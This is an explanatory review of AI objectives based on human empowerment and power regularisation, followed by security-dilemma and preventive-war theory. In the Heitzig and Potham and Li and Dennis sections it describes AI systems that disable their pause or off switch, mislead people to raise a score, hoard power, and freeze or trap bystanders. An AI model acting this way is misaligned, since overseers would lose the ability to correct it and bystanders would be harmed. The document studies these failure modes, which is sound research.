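In the first version, a bystander counted as disempowered if her average empowerment was lower in the last five rounds of training than in the first five, while the user's was higher. The revised version compares the trained assistant with a reference assistant. Let J(π) be the total empowerment the bystander can expect if the assistant follows policy π, with later amounts discounted. The trained assistant disempowers her if J(trained) is less than J(reference).

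The revised version also includes a theorem about how such losses arise. If an assistant systematically chooses actions that raise the user's empowerment at the bystander's expense, these local trade-offs add up to a net loss for her. A standard identity from reinforcement learning shows why. Suppose the trained assistant takes action a in state s and then hands over to the reference assistant for good. Let D(s, a) be the bystander's total from then on, minus what it would have been if the reference assistant had already been in charge at s. Then

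J(trained) − J(reference) = E[ D(s₀, a₀) + γD(s₁, a₁) + γ²D(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the states and actions are the ones that occur when the trained assistant stays in charge.

To see this, suppose the trained assistant takes only one step before handing over to the reference assistant. The expected difference from using the reference assistant throughout is the first term. A second step before the handover adds the second term, and so on until the trained assistant never hands over. If every term is negative on average, so is the sum. For example, with no discounting, if three actions take 0.3 bits from the bystander, take another 0.2 and give back 0.1, she ends up 0.4 bits worse off.

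Each D includes the later consequences of an action, so a push that shuts the hallway for an hour counts for much more than one that shuts it for a moment. This makes the theorem correct but rather unsurprising, since it assumes that the assistant keeps making trades that are bad for the bystander overall. It does not show that an assistant will often have the chance to make such trades. Evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

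The result depends on which reference assistant is chosen as the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bystander can expect 10 bits over an episode with an assistant that stands still, 8 with one that moves at random, and 7 with the trained one. She has lost 3 bits relative to the motionless assistant and 1 relative to the random one. If the reference is an older model that would have left her with 6, she has gained 1. A motionless assistant seems the natural baseline for asking whether the bystander would be better off without the assistant, although it still takes up a cell and might block the hallway. A random assistant is a more lenient baseline because it also pushes boxes into people's way.

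### Why more capable assistants may do less harm

A more capable assistant does not necessarily do more harm. The assistant that could only push boxes harmed the bystander about as much as the one that could also pull them, and it helped the user less. New abilities give an assistant new ways to help without hurting anyone, as well as new ways to hurt people. An invented example shows how the harm can fall and then rise as an assistant gains abilities.

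| The assistant can | What it does | User's change in bits | Bystander's change in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Pushes the box into the hallway | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| Push and pull | Pulls the box into an empty corner | +2.1 | 0 |
| Push, pull and freeze people | Freezes the bystander | +2.2 | −3.0 |

In each row, the assistant does whatever is best for the user, which in the second row happens not to harm the bystander. If pulling the box were worth 1.9 bits to the user instead of 2.1, the assistant would go back to shutting the hallway. That would give the user a tenth of a bit more, and the assistant gives no weight to the bystander's loss of empowerment, however large.

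Whether the assistant has a body also matters. An assistant without one, which moves boxes from outside the grid, has far more actions available, but it can't block a corridor by standing in it.

### Would it help to know the user's goal?

Myers and colleagues give several reasons for not trying to infer what people want. People act against their own goals, change their minds and may not know what their goals are, and an assistant that acts on a slightly wrong guess can do serious harm. In support of empowerment, they also prove that effective empowerment, calculated over a long enough horizon, sets a lower bound on the square of the person's average reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, that every state can be reached, and that the person is roughly rational. The result covers only one person and the assistant, so it gives no guarantee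 for a bystander.

The assumption about rewards is strong even for the user. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that we care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust is. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and an assistant chooses what her actions can affect. It can give her a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with her goals. She can flip one switch or none at each step, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, and her empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. Or it can freeze the switches and let her reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps. Including the case where she reaches none, there are 13 possible histories, so her empowerment is about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment gives her the switches, which leaves her unable to achieve any of her goals.

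Klyubin and colleagues noticed something similar in 2005. On their measure, an animal that can produce and see a flash of light in total darkness has more empowerment than one that can't, whether or not the flash is useful.

An assistant that knew the user's goal would not make this mistake. It would probably also do less accidental damage, since it could leave the boxes alone once the user's route was clear. Yang and colleagues similarly explain that their assistant leaves the box in the hallway because it knows neither person's goal. The revised version includes an assistant that is told the user's goal and rewarded for making the user more likely to reach it. This is the most favourable case for goal inference, because a real assistant would have to guess the goal.

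An assistant that knows the user's goal can still disempower a bystander. If the quickest way to clear the user's route is to push a box into the hallway, an assistant whose only objective is the user's goal will do it, even if the box blocks the bystander. Assistants that don't know the user's goal also have objectives that ignore the bystander, and fixing this in either case means giving the bystander some weight.

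### Side effects and means

In the hallway, the bystander's loss did not help the user, who would have gained as much if the assistant had stepped aside. The assistant's training did not reward it for leaving the bystander with less, either. Her loss was a side effect that required no conflict between the two people's goals and no wish by anyone to take her power. An AI system can therefore leave people with less power without having a reason to want that, which matters for arguments about AI risk because people making them often look for such a reason.

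Freezing the bystander is a different case. The more the assistant froze her, the more empowerment the user had and the less she had. This is probably because a bystander who moves around gets in the user's way and makes the results of the user's moves harder to predict. If so, the user gained by means of her loss, and this is seizure on the user's behalf. Even here, how much power she had played no part in the assistant's reason for freezing her, which would apply equally to an inanimate object that moved around in the user's way.

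Both cases depend on the layout. Yang and colleagues say that disempowerment requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time. Starting with a trapped user makes the contrast stronger but is not strictly necessary. A box reduces the bystander's empowerment far more when it blocks a bottleneck. If she can reach any of 20 cells in an open room, a box that takes up one of them reduces her empowerment by log₂(20/19), or about 0.07 bits. If the same box shuts her into five cells, the loss is log₂(20/5) = 2 bits.

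The bystanders also had little chance to respond. In the first version, both people had stopped learning before the assistant's training began, like the human in Harris and Suo's gridworld. In the revised version, they follow a fixed route-planning rule. They can walk around a box if there is a way round, but they can't learn to anticipate the assistant, complain to its owner or switch it off. People in a real hospital would do all three, which would probably prevent many of the losses. This would not help much against an assistant that can push a heavy box into a doorway but can't pull it out.

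The estimate may also exaggerate the bystander's loss, because it assumes that everyone moves at random after the first move. A long detour can then score nearly as badly as a dead end, even for a bystander who knows the way. But in the 106 grids where the bystander lost empowerment, she also earned significantly less reward than she did with an assistant that counted her empowerment along with the user's, so at least part of the loss was real.

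## Objectives that count other agents' power

The assistants that trapped or froze a bystander had objectives that gave no weight to her power. Two designs are meant to correct this. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes an AI system whose only reward comes from the power of the people around it. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) describes training agents to limit how badly any one of them could hurt another.

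### From goals to bits

Heitzig and Potham define a goal as a set of states, such as all those in which Alice has a cup of tea. Their AI never guesses which goal she actually has. It considers every goal she might have and works out her power in four steps:

1. For each goal, the AI predicts what Alice would do if she had it. The prediction allows for her habits, her mistakes and what she expects other people to do. It also assumes that she expects the worst from the AI, within the limits of what the AI has promised.
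2. The AI calculates the probability p(g) that she would reach goal g if she acted as predicted, other people pursued goals of their own, and the AI followed its real policy.
3. It combines these probabilities into an effective number of goals, X = Σ p(g)^ζ, where ζ is a number greater than 1.
4. It converts the result into bits: W = log₂ X.

Suppose Alice wants either tea or coffee, and a machine with two buttons can make her one drink. With ζ = 2, her power is as follows.

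| What the machine does | Chance of getting tea if she wants tea | Chance of getting coffee if she wants coffee | X | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels the buttons and promises to obey them | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The same, but Alice presses the wrong button 10% of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.70 |
| Makes tea without asking | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves the buttons unlabelled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

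The exponent ζ gives extra weight to certainty. If ζ were 1, offering unlabelled buttons would score the same as making tea without asking, because the two chances add up to 1 in both cases. The machine has a reason to make promises because Alice is assumed to expect the worst. She would not know which unlabelled button to press, however sensibly the machine planned to respond.

Alice's predicted behaviour depends on the AI's promises but not on the policy it eventually adopts. The AI can therefore learn how people behave before choosing its own policy, much as in Harris and Suo's gridworld.

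### Combining people

Suppose an AI can either leave two people with an effective number of goals of 4 each, or leave one with 7 and the other with 2. Adding these numbers ranks the unequal result higher, by 9 to 8, but adding their logarithms ranks the equal result higher, because 4 × 4 = 16 is more than 7 × 2 = 14. Adding up people's power in bits is the same as adding logarithms, so it already favours equality to some extent.

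Heitzig and Potham favour it more strongly. The AI's reward at each moment is

U = −(1/X₁^ξ + 1/X₂^ξ + …)^η,

where ξ controls the aversion to inequality between people. They set ξ to 1, so the AI tries to make the sum of the reciprocals small.

| Effective numbers of goals | Sum | Product | Sum of reciprocals (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 16 | 0.500 |
| 7 and 2 | 9 | 14 | 0.643 |
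| 10 and 2 | 12 | 20 | 0.600 |
| 1,000 and 2 | 1,002 | 2,000 | 0.501 |

With 10 goals for the first person and 2 for the second, the sum of logarithms favors the unequal result, but the sum of reciprocals still favors the equal one. No further gain for the first person could change that, because the second person's 2 goals already contribute 0.5 to the sum of reciprocals.

The exponent η discourages uneven power over time. Under one plan, one person has 2 goals and another has 4, and they later swap. Under a second plan, both have 2 now and 4 later. If the AI weights both periods equally and η is 1, the two plans score the same. With η above 1, the AI prefers the swap because it keeps total power the same in both periods.

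Setting ξ to 1 protects what Heitzig and Potham call a person's last binary choice. If two people have 2 goals each, the reciprocals add up to 1. If one person is left with a single goal, that person's reciprocal alone is 1, so no gain for the other can compensate.

The protection can fail when two other people gain power. If three people can each achieve 2 goals, the reciprocals add up to 1.5. If one person drops to 1 goal and the other two rise to 10, the total is 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2, and the AI would prefer this lower total. Heitzig and Potham expect such a system not to disempower humans "by definition", but the definition covers people's combined power rather than the power of each person.

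A larger ξ gives each person more protection. Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that gains to k other people cannot make up for the loss of someone's last choice if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person from a trade that benefits a million others would therefore require a ξ of about 20. At that value, the AI's objective would depend almost entirely on the power of the least powerful people.

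The 2026 paper also derives the formula from axioms. One requires the total to increase when bits move from a more powerful person to a less powerful one without reversing their order. This rules out adding up bits, since the transfer would leave that sum unchanged. Another requires that adding an infinitely powerful person make no difference. Adding anyone with finite power makes the total worse, because each new person contributes another positive reciprocal. This never affects the AI's choices in the models, where the population is fixed, but it would matter to a system that could influence how many people there are. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that problems of population ethics are likely to arise in very large settings.

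### What the AI would do

In Heitzig and Potham's only experiment, a locked door separates a simulated human from a goal cell in a gridworld. The AI does not know which cell the human wants to reach and treats every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. The experiment is a useful proof of concept, but it included only one human, so it could not test whether the formula protects bystanders.

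The other results are calculations for small invented situations. In one, the AI chooses how many options to offer someone who sometimes picks the wrong one. An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible. Heitzig and Potham's AI offers about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, it offers 19 options, and the effective number of goals is 5.3. Offering only 5 would give 3.5, and offering 100 would give 2.8 because the person would often choose wrongly.

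The AI also asks people to confirm their orders. Suppose someone gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and a goal loses 1% of its value with each step of delay. According to the 2025 paper, the AI asks for confirmation twice before acting. The 2026 paper also counts the delay in the first round of questions, so the AI asks only once. One confirmation raises the chance that the AI eventually does the right thing from 90% to nearly 99%.

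An AI dividing resources between two people splits them equally if each extra unit gives a person no more bits of power than the one before. It may split them unequally otherwise, because its inequality aversion applies to power, not resources. In one of the paper's examples, a person's bits equal the square of their share, and the AI gives everything to one person. It prefers the lower sum of the reciprocals of 2^bits, which is 1.5 for this split and about 1.68 for an equal one.

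### Useless options and unwanted protection

The AI doesn't need to know what Alice wants, but someone still has to decide which goals she might have. Heitzig and Potham suggest extracting them from language models, which would require statistics about people's goals in general rather than data about Alice. They acknowledge that the result depends on how finely one divides goals. Under one of their axioms, power from independent sources adds up, so a panel of seven switches she can set freely adds 7 bits if each pattern counts as a separate goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found this problem with empowerment, and it arises here even if nobody cares about the switches.

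One of Heitzig and Potham's alternatives is to treat every possible state as a goal. This removes the arbitrary choice but would still count the switches. Their other, more promising suggestion is for the AI to weight goals by how likely Alice is to have them and update the weights as it observes her. The AI would then fall between a purely empowering system and an assistant that infers what people want. The weights would reduce the value of useless switches but bring back the risk of acting on a wrong guess about her goals.

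An AI that protects people's future power may also overrule them. In another of the 2025 examples, the AI can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. The pill adds an option, but taking it would end nearly all the others. If the person can otherwise reach 100 goals and the AI discounts the future by 1% per step, it provides the pill only if the chance that the person takes it is below about one in a million per step. The calculation doesn't distinguish between taking the pill after careful thought and taking it by accident. Most people would welcome this caution about a coma pill, but the same reasoning applies to any choice that permanently narrows a person's options, such as joining a monastery.

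The reasoning also applies to switching off the AI. In most of the cases Heitzig and Potham examine, the AI lets people pause it but not destroy it, because destruction would permanently deprive them of its help. But it may also disable the pause button. In a 2026 calculation where the AI's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100, it leaves the button working only if it expects the chance of a pause to be below about 9%. By the same formula, the limit would be about 1% if its help raised that power from 50 to 100. The more useful the AI thinks it is, the less it tolerates interruption, which is dangerous if it overestimates its usefulness.

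Deception can raise the score too. Suppose two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each has one goal. If both know what the other will do, one defects and is certain to succeed, while the other cooperates and succeeds with probability 1/3. If the AI convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate, and each succeeds with probability 3/4. With ζ = 2, the reciprocals of the squared probabilities add up to 10 when they know the truth and to about 3.6 when they are misled. A lower sum gives a higher score, so the AI prefers to mislead them.

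Heitzig and Potham reply that such effects occur only when they increase total human power, so it is unclear whether they are undesirable. This reply depends on the metric capturing what matters about power, which these cases give reason to doubt. Heitzig and Potham also suggest penalising the AI when people's beliefs about one another differ from its own predictions. This answers the deception case better, but it adds a separate rule for something the power metric was supposed to handle.

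### Power that the AI keeps

The metric leaves out the AI's own power. Heitzig and Potham describe a row of boxes of switches that each control some part of the world. Suppose each box has two switches with labels that people can read and three with labels that only the AI can read. The AI opens every box, gives Alice the switches she can read and keeps the rest, since handing over switches she can't use would delay opening the next box. After ten boxes, Alice controls 20 switches and the AI controls 30.

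Alice has lost nothing, so this is growth, even though the AI gained more than she did. Heitzig and Potham think it debatable whether such power-seeking is a problem when human power rises with it. In the simplest version, the AI never uses its switches, but it does flip them if the next box opens only after someone has done so.

Much of the power the AI gives people may also be a conditional ability, like that of the pizza eaters, because the calculation assumes that the AI will keep following its policy. If Alice can reach 16 goals with the AI's help and 2 without it, her power is 4 bits by this metric, but it would fall to 1 bit if the AI broke down. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as though it had a small chance, at each step, of failing or of starting to minimise human power, which would give it a reason to leave people able to manage without it. Nobody seems to have tested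 this, and the strength of the effect would depend on the probability the designers chose.

### The capacity to harm

Li and Dennis measure this kind of dependence directly. The power of agent j over agent i is

(i's expected reward if everyone behaves as usual) − (the least i could expect if j changed one action).

After that one action, j goes back to its usual policy. The measure therefore captures what j could do to i at short notice, whether through malice, a fault or a change of goals.

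The baseline is what i gets now, so an agent that already treats i as badly as it can counts as having no power over i. A low score can therefore mean either that i is safe or that i has nothing left to lose. Helping i raises the score, because an agent that provides most of i's reward can also take it away.

Each agent then maximises its task reward minus λ times the others' power over it, where λ is the weight given to that power. In a game Li and Dennis call Attack-Defense, a player can choose a risky action that yields 3 but lets the opponent cut that to 0, or a safe one that always yields 2. The risky action is worth 3 − 3λ, so the player switches to the safe one when λ is above 1/3. The opponent then loses the ability to do harm, but it can still get 3 by playing normally, and its POWER, in Stavrianos and Turner's sense, stays the same.

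The penalty has to apply in every state, including those the agents would normally never reach. Li and Dennis give the example of workers who could form an efficient assembly line but work separately because one saboteur could stop the line. If the penalty applied only at the start, a single act of sabotage would put the workers in a state where the penalty no longer counted. They would then form the assembly line, trusting the saboteur more than they did before the sabotage.

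Nash's theorem does not directly guarantee an equilibrium here, because each agent's payoff depends on what others could do as well as what they do. Li and Dennis address this by constructing a second game in which an adversary may take control of another player for one step. In Attack-Defense, if the adversary takes over with probability λ, the risky action is worth 3 × (1 − λ) + 0 × λ, which is again 3 − 3λ. The equilibria of the second game are therefore also equilibria of the game with the penalty.

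Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR) is a training method that occasionally replaces a partner's action with a harmful one. A second method, Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM), subtracts a penalty from the reward at every step. To calculate the penalty, PRIM has to try out the partner's most harmful action in a simulator that it can reset.

### What the agents gave up

Li and Dennis tested both methods in a version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup. One cook has onions and the other has tomatoes, and a soup must contain three of the same ingredient. Each cook has a distant private pot, and they share a closer one. The team makes nine soups if one cook uses the shared pot and the other uses a private one, but only eight if both use private pots. The shared pot is risky because the other cook can ruin a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. In a more dangerous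 version, mixing ingredients causes an explosion and a 100,000-point penalty.

| Version | Training | Task reward | Average power over each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | Task reward only | 104.9 | 210 |
| Soup | SBPR | 94.2 | 95 |
| Soup | PRIM | 94.4 | 81 |
| Explosion | Task reward only | 104.7 | 191,000 |
| Explosion | SBPR | 105.0 | 188,000 |
| Explosion | PRIM | 94.2 | 135 |

Limiting power reduced the task reward by about a tenth, roughly the difference between nine soups and eight. In the explosion version, PRIM gave up about 10 points per episode to avoid a possible loss of 100,000. That is worthwhile only if a partner would otherwise cause an explosion more than about once in 10,000 episodes.

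SBPR had no clear effect on power in the explosion version. Li and Dennis had set λ to 0.0001, so harmful actions were very rare in training. When they used an adversary that always tried to interfere, power fell to about the level PRIM achieved, but task reward fell to 65.5.

The two cooks in these results share the same reward, so anything that hurts one hurts the other, and it hardly matters whose exposure they reduce. But an AI and its overseers may have different rewards, and Li and Dennis's penalty would then make the AI limit the overseers' power over it. If they can reduce its reward by 10 points by switching it off, it can avoid the penalty by disabling the switch. To protect people, designers would have to penalise the AI for its own power over them. They would then need to measure what people stand to lose, which brings back the difficulty of specifying people's goals.

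A different approach changes how a team shares credit. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) considers teams of language models in which one agent might suppress the others to make its contribution look larger. Its method gives almost no reward for redundant steps, even when the agent taking them helped the team succeed. This removes one motive for dominating the team but does not limit the damage a dominant agent could do if it failed.

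Heitzig and Potham suggest another way to limit the loss of performance, which is to make human power a constraint rather than the whole objective. The AI would help its user as usual but choose only actions that it did not expect to reduce total human power in the long run. It would then give up performance only where the most efficient plan reduced people's power. They warn that such a constraint may be impossible to satisfy, for example after a flood that left people worse off whatever the AI did.

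## The security dilemma and preventive attack

Li and Dennis's measure of power counts the harm an agent could do, whether or not it intends any. States often judge one another the same way, so one state's growth can alarm its neighbours even if it takes nothing from them. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, traced the problem to the lack of any authority above the groups involved. In what he called the security dilemma, a group that fears attack acquires power to protect itself, but this makes other groups less secure, so they prepare for the worst and acquire more power too.

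Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts the security dilemma with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming law-abiding people. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy threatened states with coasts, trade or colonies. When Britain launched new ships, Germany lost power as measured by what each side could guarantee, because it could be less sure of reaching its colonies. Measured by number of ships, Britain gained power and Germany lost none.

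### Offence and defence

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is the offence–defence balance. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Suppose each side needs only half a unit of new arms to offset each unit its rival adds. If one side adds 8 units, the other adds 4, the first responds with 2, and the build-up soon ends. If offsetting a unit takes 1.5 units, the same initial 8 units lead to additions of 12, then 18, then 27. In a crisis, a state that expects war will also want to strike first if attacking is easier than defending.

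The second variable is whether states can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. If they can, a state may be able to make itself safer without making others less safe.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| States cannot tell weapons apart | A state can hardly protect itself without threatening others | New arms still alarm others, but they can restore their security cheaply |
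| States can tell weapons apart | Peaceful states can show what they intend, but attacking may still be the best protection | States can protect themselves without threatening others |

### The fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling analysed how two sides might attack out of a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". A simple game shows the problem. The numbers are the payoffs to the side choosing the row.

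| | Other side waits | Other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4 | 0 |
| Strike | 3 | 1 |

Striking a peaceful rival lowers a side's payoff from 4 to 3, so neither side would attack for gain. If both wait, neither side gains by switching alone, but the same is true if both strike. Let q be the chance that the other side will strike. Waiting is worth 4(1 − q), and striking is worth 3(1 − q) + q, or 3 − 2q. Striking is better when q is above one half.

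The threshold depends heavily on the payoff from being struck. If that payoff were −6 instead of 0, a side would strike once q was above one eighth. Jervis thinks vulnerability drives the security dilemma more than anything else. He suggests states are often less violent towards each other than people would be in a state of nature because states are harder to kill.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) doubts that such fear can explain much by itself. Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states that both prefer peace and only need to coordinate would fail to do so, since they can talk. His doubt seems justified for this game. A side that sees a 10% chance of attack expects 3.6 from waiting and 2.8 from striking, so it waits. If its rival knows this, the rival has no reason to become more afraid.

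### How small doubts spread

Small doubts can grow if each side is unsure how much the other dislikes fighting. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, model two states that must decide whether to arm, each of which knows its own cost of doing so but not the other's. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, apply the same model to aggression more generally. Aggression costs a side c. A side that is aggressive towards a peaceful rival gains μ, and a peaceful side with an aggressive rival loses d. If p is the chance that the other side will be aggressive, aggression is the better choice when

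c < μ + p(d − μ).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, μ is 1 and d is 12. Each side has a 10% chance of having a cost below 1, which would make it aggressive whatever its rival does. A 10% chance of facing aggression makes aggression worthwhile for any side with a cost below 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.1, so the chance of aggression is at least 21%. This raises the cutoff again, and repeating the reasoning raises the chance to 33%, 46%, 61%, 77%, 95% and finally 100%.

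Leaders can reason through all these steps before anyone acts. The only equilibrium is for both sides to be aggressive, even though there is an 81% chance that both would have left a peaceful rival alone.

The spiral stops if being peaceful is less dangerous. With d at 6 instead of 12, the chance of aggression settles at 20%. The spiral also stops if the range of possible costs has a gap. Suppose 10% of sides have costs below 1 and all the others have costs above 5. The first round raises the cutoff to 2.1, but no side has a cost between 1 and 2.1, so nobody else becomes aggressive. Baliga and Sjöström give a general condition for the spiral to reach everyone, however small μ is: F(c) × d must be at least c at every possible cost c, where F(c) is the chance that a side's cost is no higher than c. So besides a few fanatics, there must be enough sides that are nearly fanatical, others only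 a little less so, and so on.

### When striking first pays

In these games, most sides would leave a peaceful rival alone. Fearon also considers a first-strike advantage large enough to make a side attack even a rival it expects to wait. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, whichever attacks first wins with probability 0.7, and war costs each state 0.1. Each can expect 0.6 from attacking first, so each needs at least 0.6 of the prize to keep the peace, and there is not enough for both. An equal split would give each state 0.5, more than the 0.4 it could expect if both attacked at once, but neither can trust the other to keep to it. If war cost each state 0.25, each would need only 0.45, and an equal split would hold.

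This claim is narrower than "offence causes war". Fearon points out that an offensive advantage can also make battles more decisive, with total victory and total defeat both more likely. States that care most about survival may then be less willing to fight. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) model two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They argue that states do best when defence has a large advantage, and that their welfare falls as offence gains ground but rises again when the offensive advantage becomes very large. If they are right, a small shift towards defence could leave states worse off when offence starts with a very large advantage.

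### Preventive war

Two states can also go to war when they know everything about each other and neither can gain by surprise. Suppose a declining state and a rising one dispute a prize worth 1 in every period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the prize is worth 10 in total. The winner of a war keeps the prize for good, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1. The declining state would win with probability 0.6 now but only 0.3 from the next period on, perhaps because its rival has found iron on its own land.

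War now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to the declining state, and war in the next period would be worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. The model assumes that the rising state, once it is stronger, will concede only what its rival could get by fighting. The most it can offer for peace is the whole first-period prize, worth 1, and later concessions worth 2, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. This is less than 5, so the declining state attacks. If its later chance of winning were 0.55 instead of 0.3, peace would be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, and it would wait if the rising state gave up at least 95% of the first period's prize.

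War is wasteful here. It would give the declining state 5 and the rising state 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, a total of 8 instead of the 10 they could have shared. An agreement to give the declining state 0.55 in every period would be worth 5.5 to it and 4.5 to its rival. But in the next period the rising state could demand 0.8 of the prize, and nobody could make it keep its promise. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept when its rival is stronger, not necessarily a future attack.

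*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a way to relax the assumption about later concessions. The rising state can credibly promise any concession that leaves it at least as well off as war would. In the example, war in the next period would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to the rising state, so it could leave its rival as much as 4. Peace would then be worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 to the declining state, which would still attack.

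| Declining state's later chance of winning | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.34 | It attacks, however generous the rising state is expected to be |
| Between about 0.34 and 0.54 | It attacks unless it expects the rising state to concede more than war would give |
| Above about 0.54 | It can accept peace even if the rising state later concedes as little as it can |

Powell shows that the speed of the change matters as well as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning fell from 0.6 to 0.3 by one percentage point per period, it would never have a reason to attack. In the first period, for example, peace would be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.9 = 5.41, compared with 5 from war. He argues that first-strike advantages work similarly, because a state that bargains instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first and so suffers a sudden loss of power.

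A higher cost of war makes attacking now less attractive to the declining state, but it also reduces what that state can demand later, which weakens the deterrent. If its chance of winning a later war is 0.3 and the rising state concedes as little as it can, the declining state prefers to wait only if war costs at least 5.

### Absolute goals and relative power

In this example, both states care only about how much of the prize they get, but the declining state still attacks because of a change in relative power. This bears on the debate in international relations theory about whether states seek absolute or relative gains.

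Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), argued that states refuse some profitable agreements because their partners would gain more. He wrote a state's utility as

U = V − k(W − V),

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is its sensitivity to the gap. If an agreement gives one state 3 and its partner 5, the first state's utility is 1 when k is 1, so it accepts. When k is 2, its utility is −1 and it refuses.

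Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that such concerns matter much less when there are more than two states. Suppose a state cares only about its own gain minus the average gain of the others. With two states, the same agreement is worth 3 − 5 = −2 to the first. With ten, the other nine gain 5/9 on average, so the agreement is worth 3 − 5/9 ≈ 2.4. The first state falls behind its partner but moves ahead of the other eight.

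In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Powell instead assumed that states want only absolute gains. He argued that they still worry about a partner's larger gain when the partner could use it against them by force and the losses from fighting are low enough to make force a real option. Suppose the partner could use its extra 2 units to raise its chance of taking a territory worth 20 by 20 percentage points. The first state would gain 3 from the agreement but could expect to lose 4 later, either in a war or by giving way to the threat of one. If the partner would lose more by fighting than the territory is worth, the threat is not credible and the first state can accept the agreement.

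Grieco also allowed k to vary with circumstances, but Powell's account explains why it would vary, so it seems the better guide to when a state will object to another's growth. On Powell's account, a state's efforts to hold back a rival do not show that it values superiority for its own sake.

### July 1914

The outbreak of the First World War is the standard case, though scholars disagree about which of these mechanisms it illustrates. Jervis emphasises beliefs about offence. After Bismarck's quick victories, most leaders expected the attacker to win the next war too, and each side thought that moving first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and bring a decisive advantage. Baliga and Sjöström recount that Germany planned to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise. Russia's mobilisation therefore triggered a German attack on France, although Russia had assured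 Germany that it was not the target.

The beliefs were wrong, since trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis compares this with the war at sea, where everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal fortifications protected fleets in harbour. The navies therefore began the war preparing to defend themselves instead of rushing to attack.

Fearon thinks first-strike advantages made war more likely but not inevitable. The same states had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914, and their leaders began to worry about striking first only late in the crisis. He gives more weight to Germany's fear of Russia's growing military power. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked, it could pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and threaten the stability of Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise.

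Fearon acknowledges that even this does not fully explain the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Russian diplomats warned that it would not, but German leaders discounted the warnings because Russia had a reason to bluff. Fearon therefore thinks Germany's fear of decline made it more willing to take a risk it also misjudged. This combination fits the timing better than a first-strike explanation alone. Jervis's account still helps explain why the crisis became so hard to stop once armies began to mobilise.

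An older dispute concerns whether Germany wanted to become a world power or only to protect a weakening ally. Jervis considers the question somewhat misleading, because if leaders believed that attack was the best way both to expand and to avoid decline, the same decision would have served either aim.

Other states' reactions also affected the value of striking first. Germany's chancellor did not want his country to look like the aggressor, partly because this might turn British opinion against it. A model with only two sides leaves this out. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) studies an agent that has found a hostile neighbour but cannot be sure who else is nearby. In one example, if nobody else acts, the agent survives an expected 2.63 of three steps by striking and 1.91 by doing nothing. But an unseen agent might help it if it holds back and attack it if it strikes. Dam proves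 that striking remains the better choice under every belief about how unseen agents would respond only if the chance that one acts is at most about 0.445. This limit accounts for even the beliefs least favourable to striking, so a state that knows its neighbours' alliances may be able to judge better.

### Remedies and their limits

Defensive postures help most against the fear of attack. In the numerical version of Baliga and Sjöström's model, halving the loss from facing an aggressive rival cut the chance of aggression from 100% to 20%. Better defences can also avert a preventive war if they keep the declining state's later chance of winning high enough. But states may need offensive forces to protect others. After the First World War, France could defend its Eastern European allies only if it was able to attack Germany. Jervis notes that Germany could not be sure France would never use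 that ability to expand.

A defensive posture does not always convince others that a state is peaceful either. When defence has the advantage, even a state that hopes to expand has reason to buy defensive weapons, so buying them reveals little. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that peaceful states must then make large concessions to prove their motives. On his account, they can prove them without endangering themselves only when others can tell offence from defence and neither has the advantage.

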